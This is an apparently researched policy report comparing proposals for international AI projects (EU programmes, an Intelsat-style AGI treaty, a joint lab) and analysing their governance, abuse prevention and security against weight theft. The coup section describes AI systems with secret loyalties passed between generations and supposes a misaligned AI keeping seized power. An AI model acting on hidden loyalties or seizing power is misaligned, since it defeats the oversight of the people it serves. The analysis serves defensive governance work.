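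Much of the cost is for chips. Reddel and Pataki estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the project would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The project would install them at no more than five sites, linked by fast connections.

Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund teams at universities and companies, as they do at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The institution's own staff would work closely together on projects that need more security or a faster exchange of ideas. Reddel and Pataki likewise want layers of security, with some research open and sensitive work strictly protected. The plan would therefore share funding as CERN does but be less open.

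A board of member countries would have ultimate control of the institution. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the work still served the institution's mission and the other on building and releasing larger models. The first members would be EU countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later with less access to sensitive technology.

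### What Europe has funded

The EU has not created this institution, but by December 2026 it was paying for several smaller programmes.

| Programme | Purpose | Resources | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | Give researchers and start-ups computing power | 19 sites linked to supercomputers | Running |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Build an open model in all 24 official EU languages | Up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year | Winner chosen in June 2026 |
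| AI gigafactories | Build up to seven much larger computing centres | Up to €10 billion of public money | Applications closed in November 2026 |
| European Future AI Initiative | Run a non-profit research laboratory | More than €1 billion in money, computing and other help | Launched in December 2026 |

The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* gives the number of AI factories. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won the Grand Challenge, according to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*, which points out that the EU has no fallback if this one consortium fails.

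The gigafactories come closest in cost to the think tank's plan. StartupCafe's *7 gigafabrici de inteligență artificială (AI) vor fi înființate în Europa* reports that the EU hopes its €10 billion will attract at least €20 billion from private investors, for a total of at least €30 billion. However, up to seven projects would divide the money, and companies, universities and public authorities would all use the results. Europe would get much more computing power, but no single organisation would have the job of building a frontier model.

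The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) would be such an organisation on a much smaller scale. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it in Paris on 2 December. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) calls it a "landmark" venture. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering support. A consortium of states will own the laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose its own projects.

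The seven countries are also considering lending the laboratory 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI. That equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. Reddel and Pataki's plan uses superchips that each contain two such processors, so their project would have about 35 times as many.

EFAI's founders say they want open science, but they have not yet decided on what terms the laboratory will publish its results or models. They plan to study simulation, new learning methods and models that predict how physical scenes change. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the work as frontier AI and gives an expected start date in the second quarter of 2027.

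### Whether Europe would add a competitor

European leaders describe these efforts as part of a race. President Emmanuel Macron said at the Paris meeting that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). An EU envoy said Europe had a year or 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that construction of the gigafactories should begin in late 2027, so some may open only after that period ends.

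A European project would make the race more dangerous mainly if it came close to the leader. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who is 0.4 ahead of its nearest rival, with an enmity of 1, runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. A European team 0.7 behind the leader would not change that risk. If the team caught up to within 0.1, the leader would cut safety to stay in front and the risk would rise to 90 percent. EFAI is probably too small to have this effect, but the think tank's full plan could if it worked.

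Reddel and Pataki expect a public institution to avoid much of the dangerous competition between companies because it would serve society rather than shareholders. This would remove one source of pressure. But they also warn that this may be the EU's last chance to catch up, and a project founded to catch up could be as hard to pause as one founded to beat China.

Europe could also be less afraid of coming second or third if it had adequate models of its own to rely on. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained in Paris that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Europe's models would not need to be the best in the world to reduce this fear, so the safest European project might be one that aims to be good enough. Some Europeans want more than that, and Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former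 EU commissioner*, reports on a strategy that would give Europe 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030.

### A laboratory for dangerous research

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has studied a joint laboratory as a response to the dangers of advanced AI. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare such a laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". For ideas on how to run the joint laboratory, they look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists study viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits behind airlocks.

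People who work with such viruses treat them as dangerous from the start and plan how to contain them before an experiment begins. An AI laboratory could do the same by isolating a new model from the internet until tests showed that it was safe to connect. But a model, unlike a virus, can escape over a network or be copied onto a memory stick. There are also dozens of these biological laboratories, mostly run by single countries, so an international AI project could learn from them how to handle dangerous material, but not how to persuade rival states to share one site.

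Cass-Beggs and colleagues also consider what the laboratory should do if it discovers a threat to global security. This could be difficult if the threat came from a new training method, because the laboratory would have to warn governments without giving them enough detail to copy the method.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would reserve only "very high-risk" AI for a joint laboratory. Governments could license less dangerous systems under common safety standards, and low-risk AI would need no international rules. Companies could keep most of their business, though their most advanced work might have to move to the laboratory.

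### How the United States shared control of Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States built a worldwide satellite network with other countries when it could have built one alone. The American government wanted to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and a network imposed on other countries would have made poor propaganda. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that mainly served rich countries. Even if the United States had built the network alone, other governments would have had to allow ground stations on their territory and help set aside radio frequencies.

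In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

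Each country's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the network. The United States began with 60.1 percent, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined. It could therefore block any decision, but important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some matters, such as budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could not block them indefinitely.

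The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could hope for a better deal later. It got one in 1973, when a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent. COMSAT lost management of the system over the next six years, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate networks, which the first agreement had not allowed. By then the United States had got the type of satellite it wanted and, in 1969, coverage of every inhabited continent.

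Intelsat shows that a leading country may agree to share control of a valuable technology and later give up more control. But communications satellites were never likely to make one member more powerful than all the others combined. If AGI could do that, the country in control might have no reason to honour a promise to renegotiate.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's January 2026 plan for an international AGI project copies much of this arrangement. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese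 Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization.

| Holder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Apparently yes |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

The project would hire companies to develop its models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The aim would be to get far enough ahead to be able to slow down at dangerous moments.

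Despite its ban on frontier training outside the project, the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the member got the project's approval and accepted supervision to confirm that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The limit is ten times the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, and the project could change it as algorithms improved.

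The supervision focuses on AI research because a model that can improve its successors could speed up the race. In another note in its series, Forethought argues that a project should restrict such abilities while encouraging useful ones, such as forecasting. Companies might accept these limits more readily than a ban on every large model. However, Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate the two kinds of ability. A model good at programming and mathematics may also be good at AI research.

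A country could stay outside the project and still be "in good standing" if it verifiably kept to the training limit and did not attack members. It would then receive several benefits:

- inexpensive but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in products made with AI
- a promise that the project's members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty
- part of the 10 percent share of the project, half of which is divided equally between countries and half by population

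Countries that broke the conditions would lose all of this, and members would cut them out of trade related to AI.

### How the votes add up

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would include choosing the company that develops AGI, limiting what values the models may have, releasing a model and changing the treaty. These would need two-thirds of the votes and, in Forethought's summary of the plan, the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could block any of them because everyone else would have at most 48 percent of the votes.

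The nine founders have 67 percent, just above the two-thirds needed for a decision. If China bought the entire 23 percent on offer, it still could not block a decision that all the founders supported. Even with the support of every other outside country in good standing, it would have only 33 percent. But if all the outsiders voted against a decision, almost any founder could block it by joining them, because the founders' margin is only a third of a percentage point.

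These figures assume that every share carries a vote. Companies may buy some of the 23 percent, but their shares carry no votes, and Forethought does not specify whether non-voting shares count toward the total. The table shows the results if only voting shares count. All rows but the last assume that the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Who holds the 23 percent | Voting shares in total | US share of the votes | Enough for two-thirds alone? |
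|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 100 | 52% | No |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | No |
| Companies hold all of it | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies hold all of it, and the reserved 10 percent has no votes | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If companies bought all the shares on offer, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. It could also have two-thirds at the start, before anyone had bought the shares. Other countries would have to buy more than one of the 23 percentage points on offer to bring the American share below two-thirds.

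The only remaining check would be a rule that six founders must agree, which would force the United States to win over five of its eight partners. But Forethought's draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could end up able to change the treaty on its own, including any rule that limited its power. This may simply be a mistake, since Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders could fix it by adding the six-founder rule to the treaty. They could also copy Intelsat and require the American votes plus a fixed percentage from other countries, which would work no matter who bought the shares.

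### Why the United States might join

A president who expected the United States to reach AGI first would need a good reason to share control of it. The main reasons Forethought gives are money, talent and chips. If current trends continue, it expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Foreign researchers might also be more willing to work on a project in which their own governments had a say.

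The savings may be smaller than they appear. Countries in good standing would get their 10 percent free, so the investors holding the other 90 percent would pay the whole bill. The United States, with 52 percent, would pay 52/90 of it, or about 58 percent. If the project trained models three times larger than the United States would have trained alone, and the cost rose in proportion, the United States would pay about 1.7 times as much as it would have alone. Sharing the cost saves it money only if it would have built something nearly as large by itself.

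Chip supply is a stronger reason to include allies. The Dutch company ASML makes machines for producing advanced chips that nobody can currently replace, and other founding countries supply other parts of the process. As members, these countries could promise to supply the project first and help keep advanced chips from countries that broke the rules. Allies have more to bargain with today than in the 1960s, when the United States needed their permission more than their technology.

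Other states could also threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project on the model of Airbus, which several European countries created to compete with Boeing. Carrying out most of these threats would harm the states that made them. A country that cut off American chipmakers, for example, would hurt its own companies and might lose American military protection. Europe's existing programmes are also too small for a rival project to be a serious threat soon.

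Forethought thinks American leaders would be more willing to pay for an international project if they expected AI to improve extremely fast once it could do its own research. But leaders who believed this might also be especially reluctant to give anyone else a say. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as roughly as important as electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing the cost would be one of the project's main attractions, and the United States could probably get much of what it wanted through ordinary trade deals.

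### Why other countries might accept a minority share

The other founders would share 15 percent, less than 2 percent each on average. Forethought argues that this is still better than having no say while the United States builds AGI alone. Its plan gives the other founders influence over a few important decisions and leaves the rest to the United States, in the hope of satisfying them without slowing the project.

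Whether this is a good deal for a partner depends on what it would give up. New Zealand has no frontier developers to close. Germany and the Netherlands have just joined EFAI, which might one day need the project's permission for its largest models. France is home to the AI company Mistral but is not on Forethought's list of founders, so it could join only as a later investor. European countries might get better terms by negotiating together, as they did over Intelsat, and Forethought encourages America's partners to form a coalition before approaching the US government.

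The partners would also need to trust the United States to keep its promises once it had AGI. The draft treaty postpones the permanent arrangements until 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members expected to be in a stronger position when they renegotiated, but the partners in an AGI project might be much weaker by then. Forethought therefore suggests practical safeguards, including dividing the model weights between the founders and giving each of them a way to shut down the data centres.

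Countries outside the project would depend even more on American goodwill. China and India, each with about 17 percent of the world's population, would each get about 0.9 percent of the project if every country were in good standing. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, China would get about $9 billion of it, or roughly $6 per person. This is not much to offer a country that would have to give up building frontier models. The promise to respect China's sovereignty might matter more if China could enforce it.

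### If China stays out

China could buy shares in the project, keep to the training limit without joining, or continue to develop its own frontier models. As an investor, it would have to accept an American majority, and it might object for the same reasons the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. If it refused to limit its training, the race between states would continue with more countries on the American side.

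Intelsat is a poor guide to what would follow. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Soviet satellites were less advanced, and most of the country's long-distance calls were domestic, so it had little need to compete. China, by contrast, has capable AI developers and strong military and economic reasons to keep up. It could also offer its models to other countries that Forethought's project had cut off, which would make exclusion less of a punishment.

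A project without China could still reduce the danger if it greatly increased the American lead. Suppose the United States is 0.2 ahead of China and their enmity is 0.5, which gives a 60 percent risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose also that the project alarms China and raises the enmity to 1. If pooling money and tightening export controls increased the lead to 0.6, the risk would fall to 40 percent. If the lead grew only to 0.25, the risk would rise to 75 percent. The partners have few frontier developers of their own, so a large increase would most likely come from chips and chipmaking equipment.

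The project also has to use its lead to slow down. Forethought would accept reaching AGI earlier in return for more control over when to stop and start. But if the project never slowed down, the larger training runs would only make the danger arrive sooner. Forethought supports the plan only tentatively and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China together back the world's best AI laboratory. If both countries could use whatever the laboratory built, each would have less to fear from the other's success, and hostility between them might fall sharply. But either country could secretly use what it learned to continue the work at home. The two governments would need a way to detect this, and the United States would have to share technology that it now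 tries to keep from China. A project of allies would be easier to start, but it would leave out China, whose cooperation would do the most to end the race.

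## Who controls the project and how abuse is prevented

An AI project without rivals, whether national or international, would give great power to the people who run it. A head of government, a political faction or the project's own managers could use the most capable AI to escape the check that comes from needing many people's cooperation. A president who orders the army to close parliament, for example, needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, several commanders refused orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that their refusal probably prevented something much worse.

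### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI far more capable than 2025 systems to take over a country.

The first way to seize power is to replace people with AI systems that obey only their leader. Automating part of the army could be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Many people would want military AI to follow the law, but a head of state is often also the commander-in-chief and so has a legitimate reason to ask that it follow his orders. If the designers never settle whether the law or his orders take priority, the machines may obey an illegal command. A war would make it easier to skip the necessary tests.

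Secret loyalties are harder to notice. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. The head of a project could replace its researchers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the army would eventually buy a system that was loyal to him. Secret loyalties can be detected, but this requires deep access to the system. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues that Forethought cites, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while the teams that could examine its training data succeeded.

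The remaining danger is that a few people have abilities nobody else has, such as superhuman hacking or weapons design. A responsible project would keep these from the public, but the restrictions might not apply to its leaders. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if AI becomes as efficient as the brain. One person might then command more skilled labour than a large government employs.

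Coup plotters could also lose control of the AI they use. According to a LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups*, they would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself.

All of this is a forecast based on reasoning about future systems. Coups are rare in established democracies, and nobody has staged one with AI. Milder abuses, such as searching everyone's messages to identify political opponents, need much less capable systems and no robot soldiers.

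### Why one project would be more dangerous than several

In a note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson oppose a single Western project mainly because it would concentrate power. They argue that competing projects have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Competitors also sell advanced AI to everyone else, which gives the rest of society some means to resist. A government can work more closely with one project than with five, so a single project and the government would become less independent of each other.

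A single project could replace some of these checks with rules, but the rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Unlike a company with rivals, a monopoly could stop selling its best model without risking the loss of customers to a competitor, so it would lose only the income. A commenter on Forethought's note adds that a monopoly could sell weaker models at high prices and keep the best for itself.

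Hadshar and Davidson accept that better safeguards might change their minds. They also accept that power may become concentrated even with several projects, in which case merging them would add less danger.

A broader objection applies even if the project's leaders mean well. People normally gain influence by persuading others or selling them something they want, but a project that suddenly became stronger than everyone else would leave everyone else dependent on its goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination, and on his view even a slave with a kind master is not free. Powerful people also have less reason to care what colleagues, customers or voters think of them, and running such a project could attract people who want power for its own sake. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI might decide what happens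 next in the world and whether to give any power back.

Public consent would answer part of this objection, especially if citizens of many countries approved the project and could supervise it. But they might have little time to do either if AI improved very quickly. Supporters can also reply that an AI disaster would leave people with even less say than a powerful government would.

### Courts and legislatures

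Governments normally rely on courts and legislatures to prevent abuses of power, but much of a national AI project would be secret. Forethought warns that legislators often lack the access and capacity to oversee such work. Companies may not know how a government uses their models, because contracts often forbid them to keep the data. Courts usually act only when someone brings a case, and a person harmed by a secret programme may never find out. People with weapons would also have to enforce any ruling against an attempted coup.

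AI could make some oversight easier because it can record everything it does. Forethought suggests that the law should require complete logs of government AI use, and that software should report suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a special court. This would work only if the project could not edit the logs or secretly control the software. Congress could add such rules to its annual defence bill. It may have more reason to do so when the president's opponents control it, but could lose interest if one party held both Congress and the presidency.

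In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher wants a system that would protect democracy even if voters elected a would-be tyrant. Many current rules would fail this test. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, for example, is only a directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. An expiry date for the whole project would be a stronger safeguard because its leaders would need Congress to renew their authority. But Congress could come to renew it routinely, as it has with the Defense Production Act.

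Another suggestion is to train government AI to refuse illegal orders. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide today. However, the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and someone would have to decide what the AI should do. If every system followed the rulings of one committee, that committee could stage a coup.

The project also needs checks on its managers. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends internal auditors and a plan for responding to an attempted power grab. Forethought would divide the work so that one team writes the rules for a model's behaviour, another turns them into training data and a third trains the model. Giving the model a secret loyalty would then usually require several conspirators. This protection would disappear if copies of one AI system did all three jobs.

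Outsiders could also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model. This is a short code calculated from the model's weights. If anyone changed the weights, they would almost certainly produce a different code. But the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone had inserted during training.

### Separating training from sales

The "Pre-Training Project" is a proposal to limit what a single project may do. One public body would do all frontier pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of data. It would also test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then fine-tune the models (train them further for particular uses), build products and sell access to them.

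The body could not sell products, lobby politicians or try to shape public opinion. Competition would keep prices down and give many people access to advanced AI. The companies would no longer race to train larger models, but they might still neglect safety when fine-tuning. The race with China would also continue.

The main weakness is that the body would have every new model before anyone else. The proposal also lets it fine-tune models for AI research, so it would have capable AI workers. Its managers could delay a release, favour one company or secretly use the best model. A secret loyalty inserted during pre-training might survive in every company's products. The proposal therefore reduces the project's economic and political power more than its technical lead, and depends on outsiders who can check what happens before a model is released.

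The project could also be required to share slightly older models. Forethought suggests that a leading developer could have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If developers tripled their computing power every year and algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, leaving rivals about a year behind. That might be close enough to check the project's work today, but not if AI systems could do years of research in a few months.

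### Votes, keys and kill switches

Sharing control among several countries makes it harder for any one leader to misuse the project. The Quebec Agreement, a wartime precedent, set up a committee of American, British and Canadian representatives to oversee work on the atomic bomb. The arrangement was fragile, and in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under civilian control but stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with its partners.

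In its plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", Forethought argues that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so a typical member of a coalition is safer than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting to misuse the project, the chance that at least five of them would want to is about 1 in 1,100. But this calculation assumes equal votes. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have a majority of the votes, so the risk for ordinary decisions would still be 10 percent, the chance that its president wants to misuse the project.

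Votes also matter only while the country with the data centres respects them, so Forethought proposes two physical safeguards. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that using them required the consent of six. The founders' leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

Cryptographers already know how to divide a key in this way. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives the three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point is useless because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. For a key that needs six people, the line is replaced by a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems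 use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

Deciding how many governments must agree to use a kill switch is harder. If each of nine founders could use it alone, and each had a 2 percent chance every year of doing so by mistake or to win a dispute, the project would have about a 17 percent chance of an unnecessary shutdown every year. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce these shutdowns but could also delay a necessary one.

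### If the host country sends in guards

Suppose an American president sends guards into the project's US data centres, which would hold half of its computing power, and orders the staff to give him the newest model.

If the weights are encrypted and no model is running, the guards get a file they can't read. The United States has one part of the key and needs five more to unlock the model. The other eight founders have enough parts to unlock it without the United States, and could run their own copy in the data centres outside the country. The president might therefore lose access to the model while his former partners kept it.

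This is a strong deterrent, but it might also stop the United States from joining. Six allies could unlock the model against its wishes, even though it could block them in a vote. If the United States insisted that its part of the key always be required, its partners could no longer continue without it, and a seizure would leave nobody with a working model.

Divided keys also don't protect the chips. If the project took four months to train the model on all its chips, the United States could train a similar one on half of them in about eight months, provided it had the code, data and researchers. The partners would have those eight months to respond, for instance by withholding chipmaking equipment. A working kill switch could prevent the training by disabling the chips.

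The guards would be in a much better position if the model were already running. The chips need usable weights to calculate an answer, so the members would already have unlocked them. The president's staff could leave the machines on and give the model new instructions. To limit the damage, the project could require six founders to renew their permission every day, but a day might be long enough for a very capable model to help the guards remove the lock.

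A kill switch could stop the model sooner, unless the guards cut the cable that carried the signal. Chips designed to stop when they no longer receive a regular signal from the members would be safer, because cutting the cable would turn them off. The host's engineers might still find a way around this if they had enough time with the hardware.

Neither safeguard works against an unencrypted copy outside the project. Two trillion weights at one byte each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the president could run the copy in an ordinary commercial data centre. The project would have to prevent anyone, including its own managers, from making such a copy.

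If the model were secretly loyal to one person or government, they would not need the guards to take control. All nine founders might willingly unlock the model, believing that it served them, and nobody would use the kill switch until it was too late. Divided keys and kill switches are most useful against an open seizure that the other members notice quickly.

### Whether private companies would be safer

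Private companies concentrate power too. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to a future in which only a handful of companies have access to frontier AI. He wants a well-funded research commons where scientists from many institutions could work in the open. This would let more people find mistakes, but it would also make dangerous abilities harder to contain.

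A company's chief executive may be able to insert a secret loyalty into an AI more easily than a president could, because fewer outsiders can ask what the company is doing. Fierce competition would also give him an excuse to skip checks. But he does not command an army, and a government can arrest him. A government project would combine the best AI with the state's existing control of soldiers, police and prisons.

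Independent companies can also refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, though its rivals were more accommodating. A government-run national project might lack even that limited protection.

With more companies, more people might attempt a takeover, but each may be less likely to succeed. The table uses invented numbers, with an assumed 2 percent chance that the head of any one project tries.

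| Arrangement | Chance that someone tries | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Three companies that can check one another | 5.9% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Three companies with poor oversight | 5.9% | 30% | 1.8% |

Having several companies develop advanced AI is safer than having one national project only if the government and the other companies can detect and resist an attempt by one of them to abuse it. This requires that the companies have models of similar strength and access to one another's most dangerous systems through independent auditors, and that the army buys its AI from more than one supplier. A company that secretly pulled far ahead could be more dangerous than a national project that a legislature, courts and allies closely supervised.

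The best number of projects may therefore be small but greater than one. One participant in the comments on Forethought's note came to think that two projects would probably be better than either one or six. Another favoured AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition of several projects that would coordinate their training but use separate computing clusters. The projects could check each other's models for secret loyalties without having to race each other. This protection would fail if the projects' leaders conspired, or if one government could order guards into all the data centres at once.

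## Protecting the project from theft and sabotage

Divided keys and kill switches protect a project from its own members. The project also has to keep out foreign hackers and spies, because a lead gives it time to be cautious only while rivals can't copy its work.

### How theft ends a lead

A project that is 15 months ahead of China loses its entire lead when China copies its model weights. A pause gives thieves more time. If they have a 3 percent chance of success each month, they have a 31 percent chance of succeeding during a 12-month pause. If better security lowers the monthly chance to 0.5 percent, the chance over 12 months falls to 6 percent. A poorly protected project therefore has a reason to hurry even when it is far ahead.

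Rivals can also steal the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country that stole two years of such improvements could match a model's performance using about an eighth of the computing power. Stolen methods are useless without chips, data and engineers, but a country that has these, as China does, can use the methods in every later model.

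Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because an employee can sometimes explain an important method in a short conversation, while the weights fill a very large file. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took design details from employees' discussions, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual and did not tell the FBI.

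A rival that cannot steal a model might still damage it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) warns that hidden sabotage could make a model perform badly and waste computing power for a long time before anyone noticed. She thinks rivals would have most reason to try this when AI begins to automate AI research, because a project that lost even a few weeks then might never catch up. But full protection would undermine the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

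### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes the protections of those below it. The table combines the levels with the staff and budgets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of added protection |
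|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software updates, two-step login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
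| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

The leading states can each carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5, the highest level. The best AI model in the world would be an obvious target for a level 5 operation.

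RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another, since a thief needs only one way in. Some of the tools are inexpensive, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Level 5 is therefore an informed guess about what would be enough, and nobody has tested it against the attackers it is meant to stop.

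### What level 5 would require

Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security specialists from AI companies, data centres and government. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the measures that take years to prepare.

The project's network would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the project would keep its most important models in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the project had tested and digitally signed could run in an enclave, so researchers could not run quick experiments there on the spot. They would do most of their work elsewhere on the isolated network.

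The equipment at the edge of each enclave would physically limit how fast data could leave. A two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit a second, a common speed for an office connection. At 100 kilobits a second it would take five years, although a thief could shorten this by compressing the file. The slower connection could still carry about 2,000 words of text a second, which might be enough for a research team but not for millions of customers. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

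The buildings would follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most secret intelligence. They would have shielded walls to block electromagnetic signals, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. People would enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

The chips would decrypt the weights only internally and hide them from the host computer. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some of their protection, and chipmakers generally don't design such features to withstand physical attacks. Changing a chip's design takes years, so a project has to request these features long before it needs them.

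Protection against sabotage is less developed. Under the draft, the project would hold all outside data in a separate area until software, and in doubtful cases people, had checked it for hidden attacks on the model. But no one yet knows how to reliably detect hidden attacks designed by a skilled opponent.

### Whether companies could do this alone

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet reach level 5, and that carrying out all of that level's measures would probably require help from the national security community. For example, a company vetting staff can ask applicants to complete a long form about their past and interview people who know them, but it can't search intelligence files for their foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough.

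This is a stronger argument for government help than for a government project. The draft standard suggests that the state could give companies classified contracts, share information with them or pass new laws on vetting. None of this would require the state to own the companies or merge them. State control also doesn't guarantee security, since hackers and leakers have taken secrets from US intelligence agencies.

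AI companies do not publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or approaching level 3, that a few might have some level 4 measures, and that others were much further behind. They may have improved since. Anthropic, for example, fixed thousands of security problems during its delay in the autumn of 2026. But the task force's goal is only that, by 2028 or 2029, a company could put level 5 into effect within six months of deciding to. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

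Any developer that reaches AGI before 2028, whether a company or a government project, will probably do so without level 5 security. A new government project could even be less secure at first if it had to move staff, chips and weights to new sites.

### Insiders

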